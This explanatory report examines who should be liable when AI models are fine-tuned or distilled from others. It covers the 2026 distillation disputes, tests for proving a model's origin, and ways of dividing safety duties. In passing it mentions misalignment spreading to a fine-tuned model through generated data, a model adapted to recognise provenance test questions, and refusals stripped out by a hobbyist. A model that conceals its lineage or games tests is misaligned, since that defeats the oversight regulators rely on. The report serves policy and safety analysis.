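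Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to matter much when a Chinese developer trains its own base model on Claude's answers. It matters more among the thousands of models that share a base. Suppose the hospital supplier, to protect patients' privacy, trains A on artificial discharge letters written by someone else's fine-tune of A. If that fine-tune is misaligned, the assistant could become misaligned too, even if a doctor has checked every letter. The supplier would need to test the finished assistant and know which model wrote the letters, but a rule based on compute would require neither.

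### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, close to the amount in the worked example. Anthropic competes with these companies and drew most of its evidence from its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

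In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". In November, the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing the companies responsible.

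It is hard to know how much of Chinese models' progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered. DeepSeek's figures suggest that distillation can be decisive for a particular skill, but they do not show that it can replace a good base model.

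Distillation is not illegal, and the American companies use it themselves to make cheaper versions of their own models. They complain about access and about violations of terms of use that forbid training competing models on the outputs, but those terms are hard to enforce. According to Reuters, US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the conduct could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

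The American response to distillation has so far been mostly defensive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to foreign companies. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the standards agency NIST to help American companies defend themselves. Neither the Entity List nor the bill determines who must test the distilled model or pay if it hurts someone.

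### Should the teacher's developer answer for the student?

American courts have argued for decades about a similar relationship between companies that develop drugs and companies that copy them. A generic manufacturer makes its own pills, but federal law requires it to use the brand-name drug's label. Because of this requirement, the Supreme Court held in PLIVA v. Mensing (2011) that patients could not sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to give a stronger warning. For many injured patients, the only possible defendant left was the brand-name company, even though they had never taken its pills.

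California lets patients injured by a generic drug sue the brand-name manufacturer. In Conte v. Wyeth (2008), Elizabeth Conte developed a serious movement disorder after taking a generic version of Wyeth's stomach drug Reglan. An appeals court held that Wyeth owed a duty of care to patients whose doctors relied on its information, even if the pharmacist supplied a generic. California's Supreme Court extended this in T.H. v. Novartis (2017). A pregnant woman had taken generic terbutaline to prevent early labour, and her twins suffered brain damage. Novartis had sold its brand-name version to another company about six years earlier, but the court let the case proceed because Novartis had controlled the label and could have foreseen that an inadequate warning would remain on it after the sale.

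Most American courts have refused to follow California. A federal appeals court rejected such a claim in Foster v. American Home Products (1994), as did the highest courts of Iowa in Huck v. Wyeth (2014) and West Virginia in McNair v. Johnson & Johnson (2018). They generally reasoned that a company should not have to pay for injuries from a product it neither made nor sold. Brand-name companies also pay for the research, while their competitors take most of the sales once generics arrive. Massachusetts took a middle position in Rafferty v. Merck (2018) and allowed claims only for reckless or intentional failures to warn.

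Even California's reasoning does not support making Anthropic responsible for a MiniMax model. The California courts stressed that the brand-name drug company controlled the warning, which a generic manufacturer cannot change. A student model's developer has much more freedom, since it chooses the prompts, filters the answers, and can add its own safeguards and test the result. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past Chinese censors. If a student model learned to avoid such questions, DeepSeek's choice of training data would be the cause.

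Anthropic could foresee that others would distill its models, since it has published accounts of them doing so. But if foreseeability alone were enough for liability, every leading developer would be liable for harm caused by models its competitors distilled from its own. A developer also gains nothing from distillation it has forbidden and tried to prevent, whereas a brand-name company had years of protected sales.

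The comparison is more useful when the teacher's developer invites distillation, as DeepSeek does for R1. Some companies also sell distillation as a service or publish datasets written by their models. Suppose A's developer released artificial medical letters for fine-tuning A, knowing that the model that wrote them had become misaligned. The hospital supplier could read every letter without finding the problem, just as a patient's doctor could not have known what Wyeth had left off its label. Only A's developer would have the information, and a duty to pass it on would be a small burden. It would be reasonable to hold the developer liable for harm that a warning would have prevented, though it should not be liable for everything the supplier later did with the letters.

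## Can a model's origin be proved?

The hospital's patient can't claim from A's developer for a defect in A without first showing that the supplier built the assistant from A. Regulators who count inherited compute and officials who enforce a ban on Chinese weights need the same kind of proof. The easiest place to look is the modifier's own description of the model, but it is often missing and sometimes wrong.

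### What modifiers declare

Hugging Face has a "base model" field for each model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. Some of the others have no parent to name, so nobody knows how many left one out.

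The text of a model card sometimes identifies the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that extracted every model name from the cards of derived models. In 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, the correct base model was among those names. But *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimates, from 500 cards checked by hand, that even among informative cards, fewer than half named the immediate parent. Many gave only the model at the root of the family.

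Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, checked 101 declared parents by comparing weights. Two models showed no detectable relation to their declared parent. One may be a false alarm, because its name suggests a cut-down version of the parent, and Ritch's method can miss the relationship when parts of a model have been removed. In several other cases, the declared parent was only a close relative of the likely one. For example, eight models had Qwen3-1.7B as their declared parent, but their weights were about a hundred times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version without instruction training. Someone who relied on the label could wrongly assume that these models started with whatever safety training the instruction-trained version received.

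### Comparing weights

An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly instead of relying on labels. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models are independent, meaning that their training began from separate sets of random weights. Two models trained on identical data can still be independent in this sense.

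The test uses the order of a model's hidden units, the many small calculations inside each layer. Their order doesn't affect the model's answers, and which unit ends up doing what depends on the random starting weights. The 500th unit of a layer in one model should therefore be no more like the 500th unit in an independent model than like any other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. The pairing looks random when the models are independent, but most units in a fine-tuned model pair with their counterparts in the base model.

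The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were independent. An investigator can set the rate of false alarms by choosing a cutoff, since a cutoff of 1% wrongly flags about 1% of independent pairs. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design, and all 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different starting weights, and the test found no link between them.

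Further training does not easily hide a model's origin. The test could still link a model to Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. That is slightly above the EU's one-third threshold, so the test could work even when a modification is large enough to make the modifier a provider.

Someone who disguises a model can defeat this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust one, which also works on models of different designs. It picked out every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch, but it does not give exact p-values. Neither version shows which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Answering those questions requires evidence such as release dates and documents.

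These comparisons have become cheap. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another takes about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting downloads. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model and takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. In their test, it correctly identified the parent of all 13 derived models and found no false matches among 107 deliberately difficult pairs of unrelated models. It can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, which would help a regulator avoid counting a shared ancestor's compute twice.

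Screening a whole library is riskier than testing one suspected model. In one of Ritch's tests, the method found 98.8% of known parent-child pairs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Hugging Face had 441,895 text-generation models in November 2026. If 1,000 of them were undeclared descendants of A, a search at those rates would find 988 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 others, so fewer than one in five flagged models would descend from A. A regulator could use such a search to choose models for closer testing, but not to impose fines.

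### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A 2025 dispute showed how hard it is to settle an accusation without an agreed test. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which alleged that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The suspected method was "upcycling", in which a developer copies an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts design and trains the new model further.

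The group measured the spread of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. This gave a curve from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean the same shape. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked some known derivatives, including an Nvidia fine-tune of Llama 3.1-70B, and found their curves barely differed from those of their parent models.

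TMTPost (2025) reported that Huawei's published code also contained a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab did acknowledge referring to other open-source code.

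The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but a company can run its own weights with somebody else's code. The correlation is more relevant to the weights, but it reduces billions of them to a few curves with one number per layer. Developers who use similar designs and training methods might get similar curves. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below the disputed score of 0.927. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated models would score that high by coincidence.

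HonestAGI's analysis made it a serious possibility that Pangu descended from Qwen, but did not prove it. The Decoder notes that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. The more robust test by Zhu and colleagues would have been better evidence because it compares individual units. Huawei could also have answered with copies of Pangu saved during the first steps of training, which would show whether the model had started from random weights.

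### Comparing answers

Outsiders often can't get a model's weights. Cursor, for example, offers its Composer models only inside its own products. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same short, random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and counts how often both produce the same token. The tester then repeats this with control models known to be unrelated to the suspect. The test reports a link only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

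Suppose the hospital assistant agrees with A on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,200. The gap is 10 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is about 1.3 points. The gap is nearly eight times the standard error, so chance in the choice of prompts could hardly explain it.

With 3,000 prompts per model, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90% on two collections totalling more than 600 models. Up to one in ten of the links it reported was wrong, and it missed between one and two in ten of the real ones. Choosing the most informative prompts cut the number needed to about 500. On the collection of smaller models, going from 500 random prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. Two medical models trained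 on similar records could look related for this reason, so the controls in the hospital case should include other medical models.

Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning can make a model's parent unrecognisable. Ritch's comparison gives some idea of how the evidence weakens. The weight distance in the table runs from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. The output distance comes from PhyloLM, an earlier method that compares models' answers. It uses a different scale, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

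| Relationship | Weight distance (median) | Output distance (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and its base | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Model before and after continued pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated models from the same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Continued pretraining removed most of the similarity between the two models' weights, but their answers stayed fairly similar. That row includes only nine pairs, but it suggests that an investigator should use both kinds of evidence when possible. The last two rows show that a laboratory's separately trained models also tend to answer alike, which is a weakness of output tests.

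Other output tests have different requirements. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact p-values, but the tester needs to know the order of the original model's training data, and many developers keep that order secret. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to recognise the test questions. That assumption would hold for an honest modifier but might not hold for one accused of hiding a model's origin.

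### Fingerprints planted in advance

An upstream developer can prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint before release. It trains the model to give an odd, secret answer to a secret prompt, and later tries the prompt on a suspect model. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same answer. A watermark is similar, but it is a faint statistical pattern in the text the model writes.

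A match can be persuasive, but the lack of one proves little, because ordinary further training can weaken both kinds of mark, as Yoon and colleagues explain. Nikolić and colleagues write that planting a mark may make the model worse, and that most methods have no guaranteed error rate. The developer would also need to show that it hadn't searched for a shared oddity after the dispute began, which it could do by depositing the secret prompt and answer with a third party before release. None of this helps with models that developers have already published without a mark.

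### Distilled models

Weight tests can't detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues define a student trained from its own random weights as independent. In Ritch's comparison, the students' weights were as far from their teachers' as those of unrelated models.

Output tests do little better. The students in Ritch's comparison had a median output distance of 0.987 from their teachers. Before distillation, their base models were slightly closer, at 0.796. The comparison covered only seven cases, so these figures are very uncertain, and longer answers might reveal more. But the results give no reason to trust a general output test as proof of distillation.

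Accusers therefore rely mostly on records of who used their models. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). In September the Chinese robotics company JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling its systems (Wright, *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*, 2026). Account logs can show that a company collected millions of answers, but not that it trained a particular model on them. A model's claim to be Claude is also weak evidence, because the model could have learned to say this from chatbot text on the public web. The best proof would be the student model's training data, which a court or regulator would have to obtain from the company.

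### Descent and cause

Even perfect proof that the assistant descends from A would not show that A caused the patient's injury. Showing causation requires comparing how the two models behave. Hacker and Holweg's test is to run the same input through both versions, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an expert might run the patient's record 200 times through each model, with the same prompt and settings. If A missed the drug interaction 6 times and the assistant missed it 50 times, the fine-tuning almost certainly made the fault worse. If both missed it about 50 times, the fault was already in A.

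A third model can narrow down the cause. The supplier could fine-tune A again in the same way on corrected records, much as Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers. If the new version detects the interaction, the mistakes in the original records probably caused the fault. In a longer lineage, an expert could test each generation to find the step where the fault appeared.

Faults can also pass from one model to another through training data, even if the models share no weights. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. Anthropic had accidentally trained an early version of the model on false statements generated by Claude 3, and it repeated them. Anthropic could trace the fault because it had both models and the data.

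Hacker and Holweg want the base model's developer to test it on standard benchmarks and the modifier to test the changed model in its intended setting. This division of labour makes sense, but if the two companies use different tests, their results won't show which of them introduced a fault. The supplier should therefore run its medical tests on the base model, A, as well. It also needs to keep A, because a developer can withdraw a model from an API, and even open weights can disappear from their original page. When Ritch needed the open model MPT-7B, it was no longer on its developer's Hugging Face page, and Ritch had to use a copy someone else had uploaded.

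### What a law would have to require

A complete family history would be too much to ask of most modifiers. Hong and colleagues traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back. Their 13 types of dependency include using one model to filter another's data or grade its answers. But if every modifier recorded its own step and linked to its parent's record, nobody would have to reconstruct the whole chain. Each record would need:

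- a cryptographic hash of every parent model and of the finished one (a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file)
- the type of modification, the training settings and the compute used
- the sources of the training data, including any models that wrote, filtered or graded it
- results from the same tests on the parent and the modified model

The law would also have to require someone to keep the models themselves. This need not be expensive. If the hospital supplier used a low-rank adapter, which is a small file, it could keep just the adapter while A's developer or a public archive kept one copy of A for everyone.

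A standard form would not be enough. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to generate such records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads each. Every record had the fields the format required, but information about limitations and responsible use was often thin or missing. If a law required only a valid file, many of the files submitted would be nearly empty. Erfan and colleagues also describe a tool that writes and digitally signs the record while the model is training, which would make it harder to invent a history afterwards.

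Regulators would still need the power to inspect the weights of models that companies offer only online, to check the declared parent. If somebody uploaded an uncensored model anonymously and filed no record, a weight test could link it to A in a few minutes but couldn't identify who had changed it.

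## Who is best placed to carry the duty?

Even if an expert proves that the hospital assistant descends from A and shows which company introduced the fault, lawmakers still have to decide who should have looked for that fault before anyone got hurt. Williams and colleagues describe three options. Lawmakers can make the upstream developer address the risks of later modifications, regulate modifiers directly, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer negligence law. Other writers would divide the duties among everyone in the chain.

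### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists who study accident law often ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the damage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the idea to brokers that use a general AI model. It argues that a broker with its own compliance team can probably prevent breaches of securities law more cheaply than the model's developer.

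Suppose A has wrongly learned that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, and 200 companies have built medical products on A. Correcting A would cost its developer $500,000, while each company could find and correct the error for $20,000. The developer should do it, because the companies would spend $4 million in total. If there were only ten companies, it would be cheaper for them to do it, at a total of $200,000. If the error came from the hospital supplier's own records, the supplier could check them, whereas A's developer would have to inspect the data of everyone who had downloaded A.

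So the cheapest cost avoider can change from one risk to the next, even for the same two companies. It can also be someone the law can't reach. A hobbyist who removes A's refusals and uploads the result could have prevented any harm at no cost by not uploading it. But a duty on an anonymous hobbyist may prevent very little, and lawmakers might do better to place the duty on a party they can find, even if its precautions cost more.

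### Duties on the upstream developer

Upstream developers are few and generally well funded, and a fault they fix before release never reaches the products built on the model. According to Williams and colleagues, many already say they monitor customers, limit how much fine-tuning customers can do, test modifications themselves and leave a safety margin when they assess a model's capabilities. A law could require all of them to do this and to check who their customers are.

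Project DisCo, a technology trade association's blog, criticised New York's RAISE Act and doubts that developers or outside auditors can reliably detect critical harms in advance. It still supports baseline duties, such as adversarial testing and giving companies further down the supply chain the information they need.

If the rules apply only to base model developers, a regulator can't act directly against someone who makes a dangerous modification. Williams and colleagues also point out that a developer barred from training on certain data could get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. Such rules might also lead a cautious developer to forbid all modifications, or to store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them.

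Supporters of open models fear that upstream duties would end open releases, and some duties would. A's developer can't monitor, vet or cut off people who have their own copies of A, so a law that required this would amount to a ban on publishing weights. But the developer could test how dangerous A would be without its refusals (as OpenAI did with gpt-oss), filter the training data, and warn modifiers about known problems. Duties that a developer can complete before release would make open models more expensive without banning them.

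It is harder to decide what should happen when a model does badly in such a test, and the options depend partly on whether its weights are open. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for all users. A few weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which it can't withdraw in the same way.

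Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source software project Drupal, accepts that this is the best argument for restricting a release, but would rarely act on it. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Buytaert sets two conditions for blocking a model. There must be clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and clear evidence that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of just moving the release to another country. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, but expected one eventually would.

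Each new release becomes one of the existing tools that the next is compared with, so a series of small increases in risk could each pass the test and add up to a large one. The second condition could excuse almost any release, because a developer can usually argue that someone abroad would soon publish something similar.

The two sides may be closer than they appear in public. Buytaert reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then denied supporting a ban. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Buytaert also wants model developers to be responsible for testing. The two sides could still disagree about how much danger justifies keeping the weights private.

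### Duties on the modifier

Modifiers usually know much more than base model developers about how people will use a model. The hospital supplier knows that doctors will rely on its assistant for medication notes, and that a missed drug interaction could kill a patient.

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, written while EU lawmakers were still drafting the AI Act, Engler (2022) argues that companies like the supplier could take full responsibility if they had the model itself. Engler proposes requiring anyone who offers a general-purpose model for high-risk uses such as medicine, hiring or education to hand over the model, along with documentation of its data and training. A company with only API access can't examine or remove parts of the model, and it pays for every test question, which discourages thorough testing. If it had the model, it could test the finished product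 as much as it liked, and the regulator would have only one company to deal with.

The hospital supplier has A's weights, so it meets half of Engler's condition. It can run any test and keep an exact copy of A for comparison. But it doesn't have proper documentation of A's 15 trillion training tokens, and access to the weights doesn't give a small software company like this one the expertise to look for emergent misalignment. It would be fairer to give full responsibility to a modifier with Cursor's resources.

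Engler concedes that the proposal does nothing about deliberate misuse, such as fake pornography, and probably makes it slightly worse by spreading more copies of models. This drawback is more serious now than in 2022, because the leading closed models are far more capable and a leaked copy could do more damage.

Duties on modifiers are also hard to enforce because there are so many modifiers. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Small companies might leave the market if compliance costs too much, or ignore the rules if they don't expect a regulator to notice. Safety work could also get worse if many people without the necessary expertise had to do it.

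A regulator could begin with light duties, such as registration, to find out who is modifying models. It could also concentrate on popular models, since a very small share of the models on Hugging Face accounts for nearly all downloads. Concentrating on popular models would work well for ordinary product faults, where the harm depends on how many people use the product, but less well for a model that could help build a weapon, because one download by the wrong person might be enough to cause harm.

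### How a rule for one company affects the other

Rules that apply only to modifiers could also make upstream developers less careful. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people will do. A general developer, G, first brings a model to a safety level g. A specialist, D, then adapts the model and can raise its safety further, to s. The safer the final product, the more revenue it earns, and the two companies share this revenue. In the simplest version, their profits are

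G's profit = k × r × s − a × g²

D's profit = (1 − k) × r × s − b × (s − g)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, k is G's share of that revenue, and a and b set the two companies' costs. Because costs rise quadratically, each further improvement is more expensive than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for G, D or both. Either company can refuse to take part, and then both earn nothing.

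Suppose r, a and b are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, D adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.25. G adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product's total safety is then 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires D's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. G can still earn 0.1875 by investing as before. If G invests nothing, D has to reach 0.4 alone, and G gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost. G therefore prefers to invest nothing. D still makes a small profit of 0.04 and stays in the market. The rule has reduced the product's safety to 0.4.

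In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for D alone reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, because G would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to D. The table compares several rules using the same formulas.

| Minimum safety level | G's investment (g) | Final safety (s) | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for D | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
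| 0.4 for G | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1 for D | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for G and 1 for D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop can be smaller. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety by only 0.01. But they prove that with this kind of cost function, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum for the specialist alone will reduce safety. A minimum is "weak" if it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the general developer gets more of the revenue, and letting the companies negotiate their shares does not remove it. In a version of the model where companies also invest in performance, the effect appears whenever the market would already lead them to invest in both performance and safety.

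In the table, a strong rule for D alone raises safety but leaves D with no profit. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety is just as high and both earn more than they would without regulation. They could promise each other to invest this much voluntarily, but each would then gain by doing less and relying on the other. A binding rule prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

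These results are most convincing when a specialist pays to use a closed model. G has a reason to care about the final product because it gets a share of the revenue, but the hospital supplier pays A's developer nothing. Under the formulas, a developer with no share would not invest in safety at all, so a weak rule couldn't make it invest less. The formulas leave out other reasons open-weight developers have to invest, such as their reputation.

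Laufer and colleagues also assume that D can make up for whatever G leaves undone. This is doubtful for work such as filtering the pretraining data, which the supplier can't do once A has been trained. In their model, D can raise safety but not lower it, so the model doesn't cover the hobbyist who removes A's refusals. They acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for performance can make a model less safe, especially with open weights, but leave this to later work. Finally, they assume that a regulator can measure safety on a single scale and punish anyone who falls short, which nobody can yet do reliably for AI.

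EU law could still lead to this problem. If a company builds a high-risk system on a model of A's size, the system will eventually have to meet safety requirements, while the model's developer has only documentation and copyright duties. A developer that sells API access to such a model might do less safety work if it expects its customers to do more. This will depend partly on how strict its customers' requirements are in practice.

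Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that lawmakers should work out what each company needs to contribute and how a rule for one will change what the others do. For example, if a food safety law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. Laufer therefore considers it a mistake to look for the single actor best placed to prevent harm.

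### Dividing duties by control

Buytaert would give each duty to whoever controls the relevant choice. In the hospital case, A's developer would be responsible for testing A and deciding to publish it, and the site hosting the weights would be responsible for information about where the files came from. The supplier would be responsible for its product's design, including whether a doctor must approve each note, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

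Hacker and Holweg would make their comparison of the base and modified models a routine part of compliance, an approach they call federated compliance. Later modifiers can run the same tests, so the method still works when a model is modified many times. Each company is responsible for the faults it introduced. If a modification made an existing fault worse, the modifier and the company that introduced the fault may both be responsible.

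One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a chatbot that assesses whether customers can get car insurance and discriminates against some of them. If the original model gives the same discriminatory answers, they would let the victim claim from its developer, the modifier or the insurer. If the modifier or insurer paid, it could recover the full amount from the developer. If the discrimination appears only after fine-tuning on the insurer's past decisions, the original developer would owe nothing.

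This is harder to apply to the hospital assistant. A general-purpose model will sometimes get medical questions wrong, and A's developer may never have offered A for medical use. If the developer had to pay for every mistake that also appears in A, it would in effect insure every product built on A. Hacker and Holweg partly avoid this. They would not usually hold a developer liable for risks that come only from how someone else uses its model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. A missed drug interaction seems to fit that exception if A's developer knew of the weakness and didn't mention it. Otherwise, the supplier should bear more of the responsibility because it chose to use A in medicine.

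The tests also require access to the original model. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary public repository where developers could deposit reference copies. If a developer didn't deposit one, a court could presume that the fault was already in its model unless the developer showed otherwise. A developer that wanted to keep its weights secret could give the evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. This presumption would need new legislation. It would mainly put pressure on closed developers, since depositing a copy of an open model reveals nothing new.

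Hacker and Holweg would also scale the work to the modification, requiring a risk assessment before release for a substantial one but only a consequence scan and some documentation for a minor one. Small companies could use templates and follow established codes of conduct, but their size would not reduce what they owed an injured person.

Shared duties can leave nobody accountable. A's developer might consider drug interactions a medical matter for the supplier, while the supplier assumes that a leading model has already been tested on something so basic. Orrick points out that the gap in EU rules on documenting small modifications could similarly defeat the AI Act's transparency rules.

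Joint liability, as in the EU's Product Liability Directive, partly solves this, because if both companies are liable, neither can send the patient to the other. Hacker and Holweg also cite a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew about defamatory suggestions from its autocomplete feature. A similar duty would suit the hospital supplier, which can correct its assistant when a doctor reports a fault. It would achieve less against A's developer, which can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

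Both remedies depend on somebody noticing a problem, usually after harm has occurred. To make sure someone does the testing beforehand, a law could make one company responsible for anything the other has not expressly taken on. The supplier is the natural choice for its assistant, much as the final manufacturer is for a truck. The supplier would then have a strong reason to ask what A's developer had tested, and to choose a different model if it got no answer.

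### Which modifiers should have duties?

If modifiers have their own duties, the law needs a way to exempt those whose changes are harmless. Zhang would base liability on control over a model's capabilities, with a duty of care for modifiers throughout fine-tuning and separate liability rules for the training data. The test of whether a modifier should have foreseen a new capability would be objective, so a modifier could not avoid liability by saying that it hadn't thought about it.

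Williams and colleagues are more cautious about direct rules. They want governments to begin with voluntary guidance, such as advice to modify only models that come with technical documentation and a way to report incidents. They also want any law for upstream developers to require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should then monitor harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate modifiers. When their paper appeared in 2025, they had found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm, partly because it is hard to show that a modification was the cause.

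Guidance is quick to introduce and lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory, but many small modifiers will never read it. Negligence law imposes no costs on people whose models do no harm, but it develops slowly, and victims often lack the information they need to prove their case. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for faults that cause small, correctable harms, but much riskier for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

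If governments do decide to regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest asking these questions in order:

1. Do the safety rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the modifier knowingly or intentionally change its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, did the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would have duties if the answer is yes to the first question and to either the second or the third. For the third question, a regulator could look for an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute. A modifier with duties would have to register, describe the model, the modification and its intended use, and show that the risk is acceptable or that it has taken effective measures against it. Those measures could include adding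 safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment.

The hospital supplier would probably have no duties under this scheme. If the rules cover only the most powerful models, they may not cover A. Even if they do, the supplier is unlikely to have duties, because it didn't set out to weaken A's safeguards and used very little compute. It could still have duties under the third question if the assistant is much better than A at medical tasks and the regulator treats medicine as a high-risk field, or if A's developer had warned against this kind of fine-tuning. Otherwise, medical regulation and liability law would govern the missed drug interaction.

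A drawback of the third question is that a supplier that runs no tests has less reason to believe anything is wrong. Zhang's objective standard would correct this by basing the answer on what a competent supplier would have foreseen. A regulator could also require a few basic tests before a modifier may answer no.

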